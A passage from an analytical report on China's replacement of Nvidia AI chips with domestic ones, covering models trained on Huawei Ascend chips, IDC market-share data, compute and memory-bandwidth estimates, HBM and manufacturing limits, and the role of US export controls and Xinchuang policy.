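| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion (about 48 billion) | Reportedly over 50,000, maker unconfirmed | Pre-training to inference |
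| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training; reportedly inference too |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Image generator | 224 Hygon K100 | Training and distillation |

Huawei chose Pangu's design by simulating about 10,000 configurations and picking one that suited its chips. For example, the model's dimensions are multiples of 256 because the chips' Cube units multiply blocks of 16 by 16. Tuning then raised chip utilisation from 18.9 to 30.0 percent. The largest gain came from reducing the time the AI chips sat idle waiting for ordinary processors to hand them work. In Huawei's own tests, Pangu was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, the best-known Chinese model of the time. It scored 81.3 percent against R1's 79.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, and 64.3 against 65.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. However, Huawei had a strong incentive to make its Ascend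 chips work, and the staff to do it.

DeepSeek had more freedom to choose its chips and was slower to commit to Ascend. In 2025 it considered the 910C inadequate for training, according to MERICS, and it said it had trained R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. For V4, it tested a method of overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The method made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, but DeepSeek released only the CUDA version. The test is good evidence that DeepSeek took Ascend seriously for inference, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend. The Shenzhen team showed that the 910C could handle V4's later training. Its version of V4-Pro improved from 70.16 to 77.33 percent on tests of operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

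LongCat-2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan, is stronger evidence that models can be pre-trained on Chinese chips. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that it was pre-trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, without Nvidia hardware. In April, gmt8press had attributed an estimate of 50,000–60,000 accelerators to unnamed sources quoted by the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

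According to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed the common assumption that Meituan trained LongCat on Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The community inferred this from clues such as network speed and 64 gigabytes of memory per die. The memory clue is weak by itself, since Hygon's K100 also has 64 gigabytes. LongCat is therefore better evidence that some Chinese chips can pre-train a model of this size than that Huawei's can.

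China Telecom provides the best-documented large example of Ascend use outside Huawei. Its engineers pre-trained the 285-billion-parameter Xing 4 on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, and they explain in detail how they saved time. Large training runs often use a pipeline, in which each group of chips, or stage, holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Later stages wait at the start, and earlier ones wait at the end. With *p* stages and *m* batches, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1), so with four stages and eight batches, the chips are idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27 percent.

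China Telecom removed the pipeline and instead spread each layer's parameters over chips in the same supernode. The chips gather the pieces when they need them, which works only because the links inside a supernode are so fast. In a test on 1,024 chips, a training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, a 14 percent gain in throughput (the abstract of *TeleChat to Xing4* gives 16.1 percent). The engineers also chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrow ones, because wider layers mean bigger matrix multiplications, which the 910C does best. This made training about 10 percent faster. Reserving processor cores for training increased speed by 1–2 percent on 512 chips but 5–10 percent on 8,192, which suggests that small delays spread in a large system.

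China Telecom released Xing 4.1 Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model, in early December 2026. 정 gives the same chip count for this model and reports that every stage from pre-training to inference ran on domestic hardware. The engineers' published speed measurements show that the system works at scale. They published no measurements of the quality of the model's answers, so their results don't show whether it is among China's best. 정 also reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has pre-trained its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips.

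Image generators need fewer chips; JuZhou used 224. Shen's article on models trained on local chips also features GLM-Image, from the Beijing company Zhipu.

### Policy for chips, frameworks and models

Of these layers, chips get the most state support, because factories are expensive and US export controls affect them directly. The three phases of the national "Big Fund" for semiconductors total 683 billion yuan, according to MERICS. Frameworks cost much less to build, and export controls cannot currently reach open-source software, so Beijing encourages the use of local frameworks but leaves their development to Huawei and Baidu.

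Model developers receive less direct help. Local governments give start-ups vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year. Developers may benefit more from a closed market. China banned leading Western models soon after their release, so Chinese developers did not have to compete with them at home. In return, the planning agency has asked these companies to help the hardware layer by adapting their models to Chinese chips.

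None of the published Xinchuang rules described so far covers AI models. The seven buying standards of 2023 and the security and reliability evaluation have no category for models or for frameworks such as PyTorch. The unpublished catalogue could include them, and the reported order to state companies to replace foreign software could apply to a foreign model inside an office program, but no public text confirms or rules out either possibility.

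Based on the published record, Xinchuang governs the hardware and basic software that a model runs on, while other restrictions keep most foreign models out. However, the Chinese start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI built model series on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the published Xinchuang tests do not check for this kind of dependence on foreign designs.

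## Judging how far substitution has gone and what drives it

Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, or 41 percent. The count comes from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw, and appears in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million and its American rival AMD about 160,000. The 41 percent is a share of chips shipped, so it doesn't account for some chips doing several times as much work as others.

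### Chips, computing power and bandwidth

An analyst can instead measure the chips' total computing power or their total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that a fair comparison needs both, because AI work moves so much data.

Huawei shipped about 812,000 of the Chinese chips. Its 910C reportedly reaches 800 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) in the 16-bit format FP16 and has up to 3.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C*. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and the other 838,000 Chinese chips each had half that compute and bandwidth, roughly the level of the older 910B, they would together supply 985 million teraflops and 3.9 million terabytes a second.

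The foreign side is harder to estimate, because the published figures don't break down Nvidia's sales by model. The most likely model is the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits on computing power. Its specifications list only 148 teraflops but a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. For comparison, *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on Ascend arithmetic, gives 312 teraflops and 2.04 terabytes a second for Nvidia's A100, and 989 teraflops and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. The US had barred the sale of both to China by the end of 2022, so they are used here only to test the result. The table assumes that AMD's chips matched Nvidia's.

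| If the foreign chips performed like the | Chinese share of computing power | Chinese share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 74% | 29% |
| A100 | 57% | 45% |
| H100 | 30% | 33% |

In the H20 case, the foreign chips supply 349 million teraflops, so the Chinese share of computing power is 985 ÷ (985 + 349), or 74 percent. That is far above 41 percent, while the Chinese share of bandwidth is well below it. If every Chinese chip had performed only as well as a 910B, the Chinese share would be 65 percent of computing power and 22 percent of bandwidth, so the contrast does not depend on generous assumptions about Huawei's chips. Bandwidth often limits inference, so Chinese suppliers may have replaced most of the raw computing power on sale in China while foreign chips still did much of the work of answering users.

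These are peak figures, and Nvidia's more mature software lets buyers use more of a chip's peak performance. The H20 assumption is also uncertain. IDC's 2.2 million chips would be nearly half of the 4.5 million that the research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide in 2025. IDC probably counts smaller cards that Epoch leaves out, and if many of those cards had slow memory, the Chinese share of bandwidth would be higher than 29 percent.

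### Counts and forecasts for 2026

Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market fell to 34 percent (678,000 chips) in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent (572,000 chips), according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which draws on IDC data. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together with Huawei, these companies had 47 percent of the market. Smaller Chinese makers and foreign ones other than Nvidia share the remaining 19 percent, so the total Chinese share is between 47 and 66 percent.

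Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had described the company's position very differently. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes him as saying that "in China, we have now dropped to zero". He may have meant new sales of advanced chips, whereas IDC counts data-centre accelerators more broadly.

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure included the restricted B200 and B300. Including them could greatly change the result, because Epoch AI puts the B300's peak performance in the 4-bit format FP4 at 6.75 times that of the Ascend 950. At that ratio, about 85,000 B300s would match all 572,000 of Huawei's chips, even if every one had been a 950.

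Forecasts for the whole of 2026 agree on the direction of change but start from different baselines. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). IDC puts the foreign share in 2025 at 59 percent. Comparing IDC's 2025 figure with TrendForce's forecast would wrongly suggest a fall of 38 points in one year, when TrendForce itself expects a fall of 13.

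DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026, up 136 percent. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of the 1.65 million domestic chips IDC counted. If the two firms count in similar ways, nearly half of the domestic chips that made up the 41 percent were not high-end.

In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, respondents said domestic products took 30 percent of their AI-chip budgets and would take 46 percent over the next year (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). The sample is small, and the 46 percent is only an intention.

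### What is still foreign inside a Chinese chip

All these counts classify a chip by the company that sells it, so Huawei's 910C appears as a domestic chip in the market data. But a teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

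Memory is now the tightest limit. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a chip package with eight memory stacks. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before US export controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of these packages if none were wasted. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

The group estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

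| Chips | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, a third of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory and only 16 percent uses Chinese HBM. The smuggling estimate is speculative because Epoch AI infers it from unusual revenue at two distributors. But the design of the chips also suggests that HBM is scarce. Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, because prefill needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. It reserved the HBM for the 950DT.

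Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This costs more and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make and package at SMIC, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

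Analysts disagree about whether SMIC also limits the number of chips. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* argues that it does, because every Chinese AI chipmaker depends on the same factories and their projected output is a fraction of demand. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of that year. It estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month or more, of which large-scale Ascend production needed at most 20,000. The memory shortage of 2026 fits the SemiAnalysis forecast better, at least for Huawei. Smaller designers have less claim on SMIC's capacity and could still run short of both manufacturing capacity and memory.

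The factories themselves use foreign equipment. From 2030 Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its Ascend chips to make up for the low density of the chips SMIC can make. Stacking requires bonding machines, and the Dutch company Besi is a leading supplier. US controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Some of the machines will go to other chipmakers, but for now Huawei's best hope of getting around a foreign restriction depends on a foreign supplier.

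Market counts also leave out China's dependence on foreign chip design software. Chip designers around the world rely on programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The US government restricted sales of these programs to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Epoch AI lists design software among the areas where Huawei's stacking plan needs advances that have not yet happened.

### Huawei at home and worldwide

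Huawei's 28 percent share of the Chinese market is close to Nvidia's, but Nvidia's worldwide output is far larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. In computing power, it estimates that Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing power output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, it would reach about 3 percent by then.

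The two sets of figures are compatible because US controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei competes at home against only part of Nvidia's range. Other companies shipped half of the domestic chips in 2025, but even doubling Huawei's output to account for them would put China's total at less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

### Would it have happened without export controls?

Huang argues that Washington's export controls lost Nvidia the Chinese market. Before the controls, "we had about 95% market share", he told the Associated Press in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). 凤凰网 reports his complaint that the restrictions forced Nvidia to surrender a market worth $50 billion to Huawei. Huang has a commercial interest in selling the restricted chips, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy Nvidia's products buy from Huawei instead,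 and their engineers spend their time finding faults in Huawei's software rather than improving Nvidia's. Epoch AI, which is sceptical of Huawei's chances, accepts that this could become a self-reinforcing cycle in which export controls push work onto Ascend chips and that work improves the software.

The case for the controls starts with their effect on supply. Epoch AI concludes that they have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei without stopping it. The limits on lithography and HBM reduce both the quality and the number of chips it can make, regardless of demand. On this view, Beijing would have pursued replacement anyway, and freer trade in equipment would only have helped it succeed sooner. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who said the trend had been building for years.

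These arguments are partly about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips create customers for Huawei, whereas restrictions on equipment and memory limit what it can sell them. A government could keep one set and drop the other. How much competition Huawei would then face depends on which chips Washington allows. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips was 23.6 to 1, and that a recent rule change reduces it to 3.54 to 1. Under the looser rules, a Chinese buyer could in principle get a far better Nvidia chip than before.

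Beijing's own measures also have drawbacks. According to MERICS, local data centres receive energy subsidies for using domestic chips that consume more power. Its analyst Wendy Chang calls the policy "a giant bet" that Chinese technology can compete and that AI development will not suffer. Trivium China criticises the exclusion of the H200 because it has the same worry. HBM shortages strengthen this argument, because Chinese factories can't yet replace what the policy excludes.

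Chinese leaders consider dependence the greater danger, as Ding argued in Fuzhou. In a 2020 speech on the next five-year plan, Xi said that "security is a prerequisite for development". This argument is strongest for systems that cannot be allowed to fail and weaker for a start-up that has to compete this year. It also depends on controls on equipment not cutting off Chinese production.

### What half a million newspaper articles show

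The best systematic evidence on how Beijing reached this view comes from *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese newspapers from 2005 to 2021. Its main collection has 482,220 articles with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title, from a database of more than 650 newspapers. *Driven to Self-Reliance* measures how often security terms, such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", and decoupling terms, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance", appeared each month.

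Security terms rose sharply after the Snowden revelations of June 2013 and stayed more common than before. Decoupling terms rose sharply in April 2018, when the US government cut off ZTE, and again in May 2019, when it restricted Huawei. Before 2018, only security publications had shown much concern about decoupling. The language then spread to general, economic and industry newspapers, while references to "international cooperation" levelled off and fell.

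The timing suggests that Xi did not simply bring the policy with him. Newspaper language did not change when he took power in late 2012, and in a March 2013 speech on technology he called for more foreign exchanges without mentioning network security. By August he was citing American surveillance as a threat. Tan and colleagues also found more references to network security and chokepoints in high-level party and government documents after the two shocks, along with new central bodies to coordinate technology policy. They argue that the shocks gave rival ministries, some of which had favoured openness, a reason to agree.

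State newspapers, however, are evidence of what officials wanted people to hear, not of what anyone bought. Because the method relies on timing, it also cannot establish what Beijing would have done if Snowden had stayed silent or ZTE had kept its suppliers, and some agencies favoured self-reliance before either event. The collection ends in December 2021, ten months before the first broad controls on AI chips, so it cannot be used to measure their effect.

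Even so, the study weakens the simplest version of each side's case. American actions appear to have hardened Beijing's position, so substitution was not just the continuation of an old plan. But the position had hardened before the AI chip controls began, and officials would still remember ZTE if those controls were lifted.

Beijing's response to permitted sales is consistent with this. The H200 went unsold for months after Washington became willing to license it, and Gao reports that Beijing had also urged technology companies not to use the H20. IDC's counts imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025 and roughly 1 million in the second. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 678,000, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Shipments thus fell by about 18 percent between the two halves of 2025 and by about 31 percent in the next six months, while Washington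 was loosening its policy on the H200. TechNode still attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions on its supplies, and deliveries can lag behind policy by months. Even so, the pattern suggests that removing a US restriction is no longer enough to bring customers back.

The evidence favours a mixed explanation. US pressure since 2018 probably made substitution faster and more popular in Beijing. Export controls on chips gave Chinese suppliers private customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, but controls on equipment and memory now limit how well those suppliers can serve those customers. The size of each effect is unknown.

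### Xinchuang as evidence of decoupling

Analysts often use Xinchuang to argue that decoupling is China's choice as well as America's. FutureLogic called its 2021 study of the programme *China Tech Decoupled*. The strongest evidence comes from office computing, where most Chinese government offices could still buy Intel processors, Windows and Oracle databases when Beijing told them to look for alternatives, so a shortage cannot explain the policy. The timing also supports the argument, since the party's order to state offices and Document 79 both came before the AI chip controls.

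It goes too far to treat the whole market as a result of the programme. IDC does not separate state buyers from private ones, and a cloud company that turns to Huawei because it cannot get a B300 is not carrying out Xinchuang. Future state spending may make the two kinds of demand even harder to tell apart. Gao reports a government-led plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with at least 80 percent of core technologies coming from domestic companies.

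China's choice to replace foreign suppliers can also be defensive. Beijing had watched Washington cut off ZTE, so its decision to replace a supplier afterward is little evidence of whether it would have wanted to leave a reliable one. Chinese products that replace foreign ones can also still depend on foreign parts, as Huawei's chips do on Samsung's memory. The official aim of "independent and controllable" technology is narrower than ending trade.

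The most useful evidence comes from purchases where the buyer could have chosen either a foreign or a Chinese product. The Ningbo customs office's switch from Intel to Huawei servers is a clearer sign of Chinese choice than any national market-share figure for AI chips. An unused H200 licence would be nearly as good evidence, if analysts could rule out Nvidia's payment terms and the American conditions as the reasons.
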